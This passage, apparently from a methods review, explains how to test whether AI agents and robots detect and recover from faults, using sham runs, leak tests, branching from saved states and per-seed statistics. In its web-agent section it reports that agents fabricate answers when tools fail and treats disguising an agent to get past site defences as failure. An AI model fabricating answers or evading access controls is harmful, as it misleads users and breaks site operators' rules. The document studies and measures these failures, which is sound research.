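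To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated services with the state the same model reached in a run without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery below this baseline, to 39.9 percent. Recovery was 60.4 percent with false values, even though the models missed 41 percent of them. A false value that a model only reads can make its report wrong without changing anything in the services, so this measure would miss the error.

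Three of the six models were reasoning versions, which deliberate before they answer. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups' recovery rates did not differ reliably. A changed action is therefore poor evidence that an agent has noticed a fault. SAIL-ON's evaluators likewise found that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that some agents tolerated changes without adapting.

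### Telling the author what the checks are for

The programs' records contained evidence of the unreported failures, but the agent had not written checks that used it. Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping the programs fixed and adding checks on further statistics from the same records. Checks on statistics that had revealed the same change in other programs reduced the misses in Seaquest from 52 percent to 4 percent. A good matched control, with just as many extra checks but on unrelated statistics, left them at 50 percent. Choosing the useful statistics required knowing what the change was, but checks on 32 statistics drawn at random also reduced the misses to 4 percent.

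The researchers then had models write new programs, after adding a paragraph to the instructions telling them that the program would run alone, that its surroundings might change without notice, and that the agent could be called back only if an assumption broke. The table gives the percentage of failures that the new programs' checks missed.

| | Standard instructions | Purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
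| Codex, Seaquest | 69 | 6 |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94 | 84 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51 | 87 |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86 | 100 |

(Mistral's 51 percent is misleading, because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day, changed or not.)

In Seaquest, all 16 of Codex's new programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, while none of the 16 standard programs did. Without these checks, the new programs would have missed 70 percent of the failures, about as many as the standard ones. The new programs scored about as well on the task as the standard ones and raised alarms in 10 percent of unchanged episodes, compared with 6 percent for the standard programs. In AppWorld, Codex instead compared the answers to independent requests for the same information.

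Besides stating a purpose, the paragraph included a warning that changes might come, with examples of what they could affect. It also included a request for assumptions that would fail whenever the program could no longer achieve its mission, which nearly describes the check on rescues. The experiment can't separate the effects of these parts. The standard AppWorld instructions already stated that the program would run unattended and that a failed check would raise an alarm, but Codex's checks missed 95 percent of the failures. The warning or the request for checks on the whole mission may therefore have mattered more than knowing about deployment. Testing versions of the paragraph with one sentence removed at a time would show which part was needed.

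A general instruction to be careful may not be enough. Kraishan asked two models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of false values went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

### Ten days with and without a call

Cao and colleagues combined their recordings into ten-day deployments to estimate what detection and repair achieve together. The environment changes before day 4. Each deployment allows one repair session, held at the end of the day of the first alarm, and the revised program takes over the next morning. A deployment's value is its total task success over the ten days, divided by what the original program would have achieved without the change.

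Even a perfect repair on the day of the change should give a value of only about 0.9, because the program works for three days, fails on the fourth and works for six more. The next table gives the average values for deployments in which the program failed.

| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, purpose stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
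| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The call on the day of the change has the same role as the oracle in the thruster study. In Seaquest, it raises the value by 0.51, while the program's own checks raise it by 0.11, about a fifth as much. In service autoscaling, the checks achieve about two fifths of the possible gain. Replacing Codex with an imaginary perfect repairer while keeping the same checks would add only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service autoscaling. Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B were limited by their ability to repair the program. When the general monitor called them, the value in service autoscaling rose from 0.38 to only 0.46 with Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 0.47 with gemma-4-31B.

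False alarms explain part of the loss in Seaquest. Of the 61 failing deployments, the checks never called the agent in 22, called it before the change in 24, and called it after the change in 15. An early call used up the only session. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues propose counting a trial as correctly detected only if the first alarm comes after the change. By that standard, the checks succeeded in a quarter of the deployments. If early calls had carried no penalty, the checks' value would have risen from 0.46 to 0.60, still well below the general monitor's 0.81.

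A calendar, which makes its call on a day fixed in advance, is a useful control because it detects nothing. In Seaquest, a call on day 5 gave a value of 0.77 because it happened to come soon after the change. When the researchers moved the change to just before day 6, the same call came too early and the value was 0.57, while the general monitor reached 0.84. If the experiment had used only one injury time, the calendar could have looked like a good detector.

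Needless calls also waste work. Across all the changed deployments in service autoscaling, including those where the program kept working, the general monitor opened a session in 83 percent and the program's own checks did so in 42 percent. If each session used up a full day's work, the monitor's value would be 0.81 and the checks' 0.70. The monitor would have the higher value until a session used up 3.7 days' work.

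These are replays of separately recorded runs and repair sessions. No program in the study ran for ten days, called its author and received a repair as part of one continuous test. (Testing a recovery operation fairly also means starting the alternatives from the same saved state.)

### Predictions that failed

Cao and colleagues registered 120 predictions before the relevant data existed. Of these, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 were undetermined, and one held for four of five models.

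The most important incorrect predictions were about the paragraph added to the instructions. The researchers had predicted that, even with this paragraph, Codex's checks would miss at least 30 percent of the failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld. The checks missed 6 percent in Seaquest and none in AppWorld. Codex could evidently write good checks, so the high miss rates under the standard instructions do not show a lack of ability.

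Other failed predictions limit the case for outside monitors. The first two versions of the general monitor missed 42 and 20 percent of the failures in early rounds of Seaquest, against a predicted maximum of 10, and the researchers revised it after each round. The programs' own checks were not tuned on earlier injuries in this way. When Codex wrote new monitors with instructions to record everything and then calibrate the result, the monitors raised false alarms in 99.6 percent of unchanged episodes, against a predicted maximum of 10. Showing Codex recordings of its program failing was predicted to reduce misses under new changes by at least ten percentage points. It reduced them by four points under the registered rule, which counted three sessions that broke down as monitors that never raise an alarm, and by nine points without that rule.

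In AppWorld, the researchers chose their final definition of failure only after seeing data. Their first registered definition was a halving of the number of correct fields in the report, and it produced no failures. They then required the whole report to be correct, but counted a change as feasible only if some program got at least one day entirely right. That left 18 failures, below their registered minimum of 20. The 89 percent miss rate comes from a third version, which treats all 12 changes as feasible.

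A definition chosen this way could favour the result its authors expect. They therefore registered the third version and tested it on 16 new Codex programs. Those programs failed 112 times, and their checks missed 95 percent of the failures. Under the stricter second definition, 32 of the 112 counted as failures, and the checks missed 88 percent of them.

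## Language-model agents continued twice from the same saved state

Nobody can observe how an animal that lost a leg would have fared with the leg intact. Robot simulations come closer to this comparison by matching starting states and random seeds. A language-model agent allows an even closer match because its past consists of a transcript and the state of a program. An experimenter can save both mid-task, load them twice, apply a recovery step to one copy and leave the other alone.

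*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes this technique for a physics simulator, where the two copies have bit-for-bit identical histories. *When to Forget* (2026) uses it to compare agents that keep, summarise or delete the record of their failed attempts. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure recovery from a false observation. A *harness* is the software around a language model that passes it observations, carries out its commands and manages the transcript.

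### A false observation in a household task

The agent was Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, which did long household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. Xiao and colleagues first ran each task undisturbed. In the test runs, they waited until the agent had taken a quarter as many actions as in the undisturbed run, then replaced the observation it was about to read without changing the simulated house. In the main test, the agent received the observation from two actions earlier, with nothing to mark it as out of date. Other tests used the observation from one action earlier, or a fixed message that the observation was unavailable.

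After zero, one, two or four further actions, the run split into two branches. One branch continued without intervention. In the other, the harness performed a *refresh*, meaning it ran the command "look" and added the result to the transcript. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause differences between the branches.

### Rescue and harm

Let Y₀ be 1 if a task succeeds without the refresh and 0 if it fails, and let Y₁ be the same for the branch with the refresh. The effect on that task is:

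τ = Y₁ − Y₀

A task is a *rescue* (τ = 1) if it fails without the refresh and succeeds with it, and a *harm* (τ = −1) if the reverse happens. Otherwise τ = 0, so the average effect is the share of rescues minus the share of harms.

Suppose two recovery steps, each tried on 100 tasks, both raise success by five points. The first rescues five tasks and harms none, while the second rescues 30 and harms 25. An operator could use the first everywhere, but would want to know in advance which tasks the second helps. Comparing two separate groups of runs, one with the recovery step and one without, would show only the five-point gain for either step.

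Refreshing did cause some harm. These are the results for all 106 tasks in the main set:

| Observation | Rescues | Harms | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 |
| Two actions old | 17 | 10 | +6.6 |

The runs with a correct observation serve as sham runs, so subtracting one average from the other gives a difference in differences of 10.4 points (95 percent interval 0.0 to 20.8). In a second set of 100 tasks, the averages were 0.0 and +4.0, and the interval for the difference was −5 to 14. The refresh probably helps more after a false observation than after a correct one, but the results from the complete sets are inconclusive.

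Most of the analysis by Xiao and colleagues uses the 93 tasks that the undisturbed agent had completed. The evidence looks stronger in these tasks, but selecting them enlarges the difference. Every undisturbed run succeeds, so a refresh after a correct observation can only do harm, which lowers the sham average. The difference was 14.0 points with an immediate refresh, 18.3 after one action, 15.1 after two and 14.0 after four, so the delay had no clear effect.

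### How much the fresh observation adds

A refresh seems to work by giving the agent correct information. To test this, Xiao and colleagues added two branches. In one, the harness executed "look" but hid the result from the model. In the other, the harness asked the model to replan without looking. The table gives the percentage-point change in success rate on 67 tasks.

| | Correct observation, recovery at once | Observation two actions old, recovery after four actions |
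|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −6.0 | +10.4 |
| Replanning | −14.9 | +1.5 |

After a false observation, the full refresh rescued ten tasks, and the version that hid the refresh's result from the agent rescued eight of the same ten. On the 65 tasks where the harness could run both versions, showing the result added 3.1 percentage points, with an interval from −4.6 to 10.8. So the fresh observation can't explain the whole benefit, although it may explain a good part of it.

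By that point the agent had taken four more actions and read their results, so it may already have had the correct information. The effect of an immediate refresh might depend much more on what the refresh contains. The two columns also can't be subtracted from each other, because they differ in both timing and observation.

A model that always picks its most probable reply can get stuck repeating an action, so adding any text to the transcript might also help a run recover. Replanning adds text too and gained only 1.5 points, which counts against this explanation, but the request to reconsider may itself have been disruptive. A better control would be a sham recovery step that adds a neutral line to the transcript, with no look and no request to reconsider.

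### Deciding when to refresh

Since refreshing can do harm, Xiao and colleagues trained a small program, the *Causal Intervention Router*, to choose when to do it. It watches for signs such as repeated actions, lack of progress and observations that don't fit the last action. From these it estimates three probabilities: that the agent has received a false observation, that the task will succeed without a refresh (p₀), and that it will succeed with one (p₁). It then computes:

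u = (1 − p₀)p₁ − 2p₀(1 − p₁)

The first term is large when the task would probably fail without the refresh and succeed with it. The second term, which is doubled, is large when the task would probably succeed without the refresh and fail with it. If p₀ is 0.3 and p₁ is 0.6, u is 0.42 − 0.24, or 0.18, which favours a refresh. If p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7, u is −0.08 and the router does nothing, even though a refresh would slightly improve the chance of success. The router also refreshes only if the first probability is at least 0.876, and at most once per run.

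The researchers tested the router on 75 new tasks, each under four conditions.

| Observation | Success without refresh | Success with router | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.33% | 81.33% | 0 | 0 |
| One action old | 68.00% | 69.33% | 1 | 0 |
| Two actions old | 60.00% | 69.33% | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.00% | 73.33% | 1 | 0 |
| All 300 runs | 70.33% | 73.33% | 11 | 2 |

The overall gain was 3.00 points, with an interval from 0.67 to 5.67. When the observation was two actions old, the router recovered 44 percent of the loss relative to runs with a correct observation. Three quarters of the test runs contained an error, but most real runs presumably would not. If one run in 20 contained an observation two actions old and the rest had no errors, the average gain would be about half a point.

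The router did not refresh in any of the 75 clean runs, but the exact 95 percent interval for its rate of needless refreshes extends to 4.8 percent. It also checked whether to refresh only one, two and four actions after the point where the researchers had, or had not, replaced the observation. It had no information about whether an injury had occurred, but its checks were timed to follow the point where one might have. In ordinary use it would have to check throughout the run, with more chances of a false alarm.

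It is also uncertain whether predicting the outcome of a refresh works better than just detecting something odd. A detector refreshed in 15.7 percent of runs, close to the router's 16.3 percent, and gained 2.00 points with six rescues and no harms. The router gained one point more, but the interval for that difference, −0.67 to 2.67, includes zero.

### An unchanged agent run twice

Most agents vary from run to run. In the experiments by Kraishan described earlier, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task often ended in different states. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that success rates differed across ten runs with identical settings, even when the model always chose the most probable word. Some apparent rescues and harms may therefore be due to chance.

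The remedy is to run the unchanged agent again and count how many outcomes change, which gives the *noise floor*. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, did this with an airline customer-service agent, whose simulated customers also behave differently each time. When they reran the unchanged agent on 50 tasks, four runs per task, 8 percent of the outcomes changed (95 percent interval 2 to 16).

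They then tried three changes to the agent's instructions, one at a time. These altered 24, 28 and 24 percent of the outcomes, on average 17 percentage points more than the unchanged repeat. Across the three, 18 tasks went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average success rate fell by about one point. Comparing averages would therefore suggest that the new instructions did almost nothing. Their effect shows up in the number of changed outcomes, but the noise floor has to be subtracted first, because nearly a third of those changes were within ordinary variation.

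The floor also matters when an experimenter restores an earlier state. After Wang and Qi restored the original instructions from a saved copy, 95 percent of outcomes on 20 test tasks matched those from before the change. Two runs of the unchanged agent also agreed on 95 percent, so the mismatches are not evidence that the restoration was imperfect. When a program instead wrote replacements for the original instructions without seeing them, agreement fell 16 points below the floor for the tasks used in that test.

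A branching experiment can include a third branch, a second copy without the recovery step, to measure how much results vary by chance. Suppose that in 100 tasks the recovery step appears to produce 12 rescues and 8 harms, and that the two copies without it differ on ten tasks, five in each direction. Subtracting these chance differences leaves about seven rescues and three harms. The average effect is four percentage points with or without this correction, because chance differences are equally likely in both directions and tend to cancel in the average, even though they inflate both counts.

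### Credit to the model or to its harness

In the household experiment, the researchers scheduled the refresh in the tests with fixed delays, and the router triggered it in the final test. The model did not initiate the refresh, though it could have issued the command "look" at any time. The 60 percent success rate without a refresh already reflects any corrections the model made on its own. The rise to 69.33 percent should therefore be credited to the combined system of Qwen3-14B, its harness and the router.

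*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and by that definition the agent did recover. But the gain is not evidence that the language model can notice a false observation and decide to check it. The router had also been trained on injuries of this kind, using runs in which the researchers had planted and labelled false observations.

A harness can include a recovery step that the experimenter didn't add. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), one add-on for Google's agent software retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on the failure. The control must have the same step, as with other recovery scripts.

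The second system may even be more capable than the first. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents with faulty tools and added a monitor that reviewed their steps and checked their final answers. Correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. The monitor combined checks in ordinary code with a language model stronger than any of the four agents, so some of the gain may come from that model. Testing the stronger model alone on the tasks would show how much it can achieve without the agents.

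An agent's performance can't always be divided between the model and the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three programming harnesses. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. This deficit coincided with replies being cut off at the length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those two harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13 percent of outcomes, as did rerunning the same harness. Testing a claim about a harness's recovery step therefore requires several models and a repeat run with the harness unchanged.

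### Web agents whose source is out of reach

The refresh and the router restore information that still exists. Sometimes the source has gone, and the agent has to find a substitute or admit that there is none. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 225 requests, each in three versions, set in an invented web of 161 sites. In the first version, the agent can access the page that the user asks about. In the second, a barrier such as a dead link, a login or a paywall blocks the page, but the agent can reach a legitimate copy or another edition elsewhere. In the third, only misleading look-alikes remain, or nothing does.

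These matched versions of a task each start from the beginning, not from a saved state partway through. The version without a barrier is the sham run. Every genuine edition and every look-alike contains a different invented value, so each answer can be traced to its source. In the third version, the agent succeeds if it gives no answer and correctly reports what blocked the page, or if it asks the user for help when only the user can unlock it. An agent that breaks the access rules, for example by disguising itself to get past a site's defences, fails in any version.

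| Percent | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Found a legitimate substitute | Honest report when none existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 89.4 | 43.7 | 35.2 | 58.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 79.9 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 88.0 |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1 | 27.1 | 42.7 | 19.1 |

The second column combines finding substitutes with honestly reporting barriers. Half the runs with a barrier have a substitute and half do not, so an agent that never searched and always reported the barrier correctly would score 50 percent, which is more than eight of the 13 models achieved. Claude-Haiku-5.5 came second mainly by reporting honestly, while MiniMax-3.1-Flash found more substitutes but scored less than half as much. The substitutes found are therefore the better measure of recovery, and the honest reports are a check on reckless guessing.

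Liu and colleagues also replayed 180 recorded barriers from real websites. The average model found a substitute in 70.1 percent of the recoverable cases, twice as often as in the invented web, where the search engine mostly returns look-alikes. Its rate of honest reports, 61.2 percent, was similar to that in the invented web.

### A hint in the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested whether a hint helps one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The hint set out the access rules, recommended using other authoritative sources when a site forbids automated access, and explained how to report a substitute, a blocked page or a task that only the user could unblock. They also ran the model in another harness, Claude Code.

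| Percent | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Found a legitimate substitute | Honest report when none existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 92.9 | 57.8 | 52.0 | 68.4 |
| With the hint | 96.9 | 70.7 | 62.7 | 82.7 |
| In Claude Code | 93.8 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 70.7 |

The hint raised success by 12.9 percentage points with a barrier and by 4.0 without one, a difference in differences of 8.9. The same calculation gives 1.1 for Claude Code. With 450 runs per setting, the standard error of a difference in success with a barrier is about three points if the runs are independent. The hint's 12.9-point gain is much larger than that, but Claude Code's two-point difference could easily be chance.

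The hint tells the agent that pages may be blocked and what to do then. It is the same whether or not a barrier exists, so it doesn't reveal that a particular page is out of reach. But it also describes much of what the researchers score, so some of the gain in honest reports may come from knowing how to fill in the form. The increase in substitutes found is better evidence of improved recovery, because that measure doesn't depend on how the agent describes its source. An experimenter who wants to know what an agent does unprompted should use the result without the hint and report the hinted one separately.

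Even the plain version contains a clue that something may go wrong, because the form for the final answer has fields for a diagnosis and for a request to the user.

### When the error page announces the failure

With most of AgentHeal's barriers, an agent that requests a page receives an error code, a login screen or a notice that it has sent too many requests. Real websites do the same, so these responses are legitimate by the rule given in the first section, but they mean the agent doesn't have to detect the problem itself. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find another route and judge its sources, and is a weaker test of whether it can discover an unannounced injury. The missing observation in the household tasks has the same weakness, because the agent receives a message that the observation is unavailable.

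An agent can fail differently depending on what it receives in place of the expected data. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents denied permission to read a file honestly reported having no answer in 78.1 percent of runs and gave a false answer in 15.3 percent. When a tool returned only part of its data, without an error, they gave a false answer in 38.3 percent of runs.

AgentHeal includes one kind of barrier that may also produce no error message, a page that still opens but whose data have been superseded. Publishing the results for those pages separately would show how much error messages help. A more closely matched comparison would keep the request and the substitute source the same and vary only what the original address returns: an error page, an empty page, or last year's figures with nothing to mark them as old.

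## How to build the experiment, step by step

Many of the controls missing from past experiments would have taken little effort to run, but an experimenter has to plan several of them before training starts. The steps below therefore follow the order in which the experimenter has to make each decision.

The steps all use the same invented example. A simulated delivery cart drives to one target after another, and its score is the percentage of targets it reaches in time. Partway through a run, one of its four wheel motors stops working and the cart starts pulling to one side. The feature under test is a recurrent memory, which could help the cart estimate how strong the pull is.

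### Write down a claim that could be false

A testable hypothesis would be "After a wheel motor fails, the cart with memory loses at least 10 fewer points in the long run than a cart trained without memory." It specifies the injury, the feature being tested, the control, the measure and the smallest benefit worth finding, whereas "The cart adapts to injury" is too vague for any result to contradict. The smallest benefit worth finding later determines how many training runs the experiment needs.

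The claim should also specify whether it concerns one trained agent or a way of building agents. An engineer delivering a single cart may only need to know how that cart behaves. A researcher who claims that memory helps carts recover is also making a claim about carts that nobody has trained yet, so they have to test many carts.

### Choose the injuries and keep some back

An injury can be too mild or too severe to be informative. In the thruster study, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez found that the agents trained with a privileged critic still succeeded in every run after one thruster had failed, so their success rates could differ only when more thrusters failed. Jayasinghe and colleagues weakened a robot's motors so much that it failed both with and without their corrector. A pilot at several severities will find the useful range. In their main tests, Jayasinghe's team used six levels each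 of motor weakness, added weight and friction. Testing several levels also helps to show where a method stops working.

The experimenter then divides the injuries into a set that agents may practise on in training, a set that developers may use to adjust settings, and a set that nobody uses until the final test. The final set stays out of tuning as well as training. Krishnamachari (2026) warns in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that if developers tune a method on the same workloads that produce its headline numbers, those numbers measure tuning rather than generalization.

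For the cart, training could include slippery floors, and tuning could use an uneven load. The final test could use a dead motor, a heading sensor with a constant error, and steering that responds in reverse. Each group should contain different kinds of faults, because practising with a dead left motor is close to practising with a dead right one. Ideally, people who have never seen the agent would design the faults for the final test.

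The moment of injury should vary at random, because an agent that trains with injuries at a fixed time can learn the schedule and prepare without any evidence of damage. Jayasinghe and colleagues always changed the robot at step 500, and Castan and Olivarez-Mendez disabled thrusters at step 100. The fixed time was probably harmless in the thruster study, because failures in training always began at the start of a run and the agents could not have learned to expect one at step 100.

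### Show that recovery is possible

If no controller could drive the cart well on three motors, an agent's failure to recover would tell us nothing about its memory. An oracle can show what is possible for injuries it trained on. For an injury held back from training, a better reference is a *specialist*, a separate agent that trains with that injury from the start and is not one of the agents being compared. If the specialist scores 88 percent, the damaged cart can evidently reach at least 88 percent.

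Before running the agents under comparison, the experimenter should use the specialist or a hand-written solution to decide which injuries are feasible. Dropping an injury because those agents failed on it would remove evidence against them.

The experimenter should also check that the injury happened. Wang and Qi checked the settings that an automated approval step on their platform relied on and found that three had not taken effect. For the cart, a separate log that the agent cannot read should record the force at each wheel.

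### List the leaks and test for them

The list should cover everything that enters the agent or changes how it runs.

| Channel | How it could reveal the injury | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | The run restarts when the damage begins | Impose the damage without stopping, or restart the sham runs at the same moments |
| Error codes | The motor's software reports a fault | Keep only messages that a real system would produce, and give them to the control too |
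| Sensor values | The simulator returns an exact zero or a blank that no real sensor would give | Imitate readings from a real failure |
| Prompts and names | An instruction or a file name mentions damage | Use identical text and names in every run |
| Tool limits | The permitted range of a command changes | Choose an injury that leaves the range unchanged |
| Timing | Damaged simulations run slower, or injuries follow a schedule | Fix the interval between inputs and vary the moment of injury |
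| Start of a recovery routine | A script turns learning on when the damage begins | Let the agent's own signals start it, or start it in sham runs too |

The last channel is the start time of a drop in reward, which is easy to miss in a formula. The corrector by Jayasinghe and colleagues uses the lowest reward since the current drop began, so either the program or the test script must set that start time. The program can legitimately infer it from the reward, but if the test script set it at step 500, the program would be receiving information about the injury. The researchers state that their method receives no information about the change. To confirm this, a reader would need to check how the code sets the start time.

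Inspection can miss things, so the experimenter should also run tests. The simplest test is to start an injured run and a sham run from the same saved state and compare their inputs one by one. The inputs should be identical until the damage affects something that the agent could normally sense. For the cart, the first difference should be in its movement and not, say, in a status field. This test works only if the environment has its own source of random numbers. As Krishnamachari points out, two programs that share a random number generator but draw from it at different rates will face different conditions.

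Another test is to run the whole injury procedure on a part that does nothing, such as a fifth motor not connected to a wheel. If the cart changes its behaviour, it must be responding to a signal other than the effects of damage. This test can detect a label that appears only with real damage, which an ordinary sham run would miss.

In a leak test, the experimenter deletes the consequences of the injury and checks that the agent's response disappears. Wang and Qi used similar reasoning to test whether a language-model judge was penalising unbalanced training data, as it was supposed to. The judge gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, and it gave the same score after the researchers deleted every mention of imbalance from its prompt, so the imbalance had not affected its judgement.

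On a real robot, noise makes any two runs differ, so the experimenter can train a simple classifier to separate injured runs from sham runs, using only the inputs that arrive before the damage could have any effect. If the classifier does better than chance on new runs, those inputs leak information about whether the robot is in the injured or sham group.

### Choose the controls

| Control | What the experimenter runs | Rival explanation it excludes |
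|---|---|---|
| Sham | The full procedure without damage | The score would have changed anyway |
| Feature removed | A version trained without the feature | The agent recovers just as well without it |
| Another run's data | The feature stays in place but receives data recorded in a different run | Extra size, computing or input helps, whatever the data contain |
| Feature frozen at the injury | A copy in which the feature keeps its state from just before the damage | What the feature had already learned was enough |
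| Oracle | A version that is told exactly what failed | Recovery was impossible, or knowing about the damage could not help |
| False announcement | A healthy agent receives the signal that would normally start its recovery | The recovery routine improves any agent, injured or not |

Every control that changes the agent needs its own sham runs. Freezing the cart's memory, for example, may lower a healthy cart's score too.

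In the control that uses another run's data, the memory receives observations recorded by a different cart, while the rest of the controller receives the current cart's observations. This removes the connection between the memory and the cart's own experience but keeps the size, computing time and general character of the input the same.

False announcements of injury suit agents whose recovery routine has to be triggered. When the six-legged robot with a map of gaits ran its search while intact, it found a faster gait than its hand-designed one, so some of the search's benefit had nothing to do with injury. The cart's memory runs all the time, so the experimenter can instead give the oracle a false report of a dead motor. If the oracle's score falls, it was using the report. If the score doesn't change, the oracle's performance on damaged carts is little evidence of the value of a diagnosis.

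### Match everything else

The versions should have the same size, training, exposure to injury, information, computing time and number of attempts after the injury. They rarely match on everything, so the report should list these for each version. Jayasinghe and colleagues provide a supplementary table of the information each method receives, its training budget and whether it adapts during use. It shows that five of the competing methods had trained under varied conditions while their own had trained only under normal ones, which a table of scores alone would not show.

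For the cart, a closely matched control is the same network with its memory wiped at every step, in both training and testing. It has the same number of parameters, receives the same inputs and takes the same time to run. But the connections from the memory carry no information, so the usable part of the network is smaller. A second control with a larger network would show whether this difference affects the results.

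Tuning is part of training. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that popular learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings and implementation details. If an experimenter tries 50 settings for the cart with memory and only one for the control, the extra tuning could account for the whole difference in their performance.

If equal attempts and equal time conflict, the experimenter can run the comparison both ways, as in the T-Resilience study.

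### Check that the versions start level

Suppose the healthy carts score 95 percent with memory and 94 without. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the scores are equal, because it may have too few runs to detect a difference. Krishnamachari recommends choosing in advance the largest difference that would still count as "the same", then checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

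If the margin is 3 points and healthy scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3, then 20 runs per version give an interval from about −0.9 to 2.9, so the carts narrowly pass. With ten runs per version, the interval would be −1.8 to 3.8, and the carts would fail with the same two scores.

If the versions' healthy scores differ at the start, the experimenter can go back to copies saved during training and pick ones with similar scores. The experimenter should then check the match with new sham runs, since some copies will have been picked for a lucky score. Choosing copies this way also gives the versions unequal amounts of training, so the report should include the original comparison too.

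Excluding poor agents at this stage is legitimate if the rule uses only their performance while healthy. For example, before changing the game, Cao and colleagues excluded Seaquest programs that averaged fewer than 0.5 rescues per episode.

### Fix the analysis before the final runs

The choice of measure can decide which method wins. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, compared four ways of stabilising the training of a language model. COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40. On peak training reward within 100 steps, GSPO came first and COMBO, which never completed the 100 steps, came fourth. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these results could have recommended either method.

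Before the final runs, the experimenter should write down the main measure and its scale, the periods over which to average the lowest level and the plateau, the number of training runs, and the one comparison that tests the claim. The experimenter should correct for the number of any further comparisons, since about one in 20 will look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if there is no real effect. It is also worth registering predictions, as Cao and colleagues did.

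The plan also has to cover runs that crash or never recover. Krishnamachari advises writing the exclusion rules in advance, never excluding a run because of its score, and reporting how many runs were lost. A crash is often a result in itself. The thruster study averages positioning error over successful episodes only, so an agent that fails the hardest runs can look more precise than one that completes them. For the cart, a crash should count as missing all the remaining targets.

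Some researchers make averages steadier by dropping the best and worst quarters of the runs. Patterson and colleagues object that this can hide agents that fail catastrophically, which are surely among the most important to see after an injury.

On physical robots, the order of the runs also matters, because batteries drain and joints wear. If all the sham runs come first, the injury will look worse than it is. Krishnamachari recommends running both conditions on each machine and shuffling the order.

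### The cart's results

The cart and these figures are invented. There are 20 carts of each kind, each from its own training run, and every cart drives both with the motor working and with it dead.

| | Sham run | Lowest level | Later plateau | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 95 | 30 | 75 | 20 |
| Without memory | 94 | 30 | 45 | 49 |

The lasting loss is the sham score minus the plateau. With the sham scores as the baseline, the recovery fractions are:

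(75 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 0.69 with memory

(45 − 30) / (94 − 30) = 0.23 without memory

The difference in differences is 49 − 20, or 29 points. At the lowest level, the losses are 65 and 64 points, so the memory helped only afterwards.

Each cart has its own lasting loss. If these losses have a standard deviation of 12 points in both groups, the standard error of the difference is:

12 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 3.8

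For 40 carts in two groups, the 95 percent interval extends 2.02 standard errors, or 7.7 points, on either side of the estimate, from about 21 to 37. The whole interval is above the 10 points the claim required.

The other controls narrow the explanation. Suppose the specialist settles at 88, a cart whose memory is frozen when the injury occurs settles at 47, and a cart whose memory receives an uninjured cart's observations settles at 46. The memory's benefit then depends on what it records after the motor fails. The cart with memory also closes 30 of the 43 points between the control and the specialist, so it recovers well but not as fully as it could.

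### Why the seed is the unit

The 20 carts of each kind share a training method, but each starts from its own seed. Patterson and colleagues compare a training method to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to an individual. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times tells you precisely how that rat behaves but little about how much other rats differ from it.

In statistics, *pseudoreplication* is the error of counting related observations as if they were independent. Krishnamachari gives the example of a simulation that sends a million data packets in a single run. The sample size is still one, because all the packets come from the same run.

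Suppose each score for each cart comes from 100 targets. If the experimenter treated all 2,000 targets behind each group's average as independent, the interval would be about 26 to 32, less than half as wide as the correct one. Testing a single cart of each kind on 2,000 targets, with the same scores, would give the same interval, but the experimenter could not tell the effect of memory from that of a lucky training run.

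Testing each cart on more targets helps only a little. With 100 targets per score, random variation in the test scores accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance in lasting loss. Eliminating that variation would lower the standard deviation from 12 to about 10.8, and the interval would still extend 6.9 points each way.

The thruster study shows how large the effect can be. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested 5,120 episodes per condition but trained with only three seeds. The memoryless agent had a success rate of 66.4 percent. An interval based on the episodes would extend about 1.3 points either side of that rate, but one based on the three seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, extends 7.2. The interval for the recurrent agent's 3.8-point lead, also based on seeds, runs from roughly −3 to 10 points.

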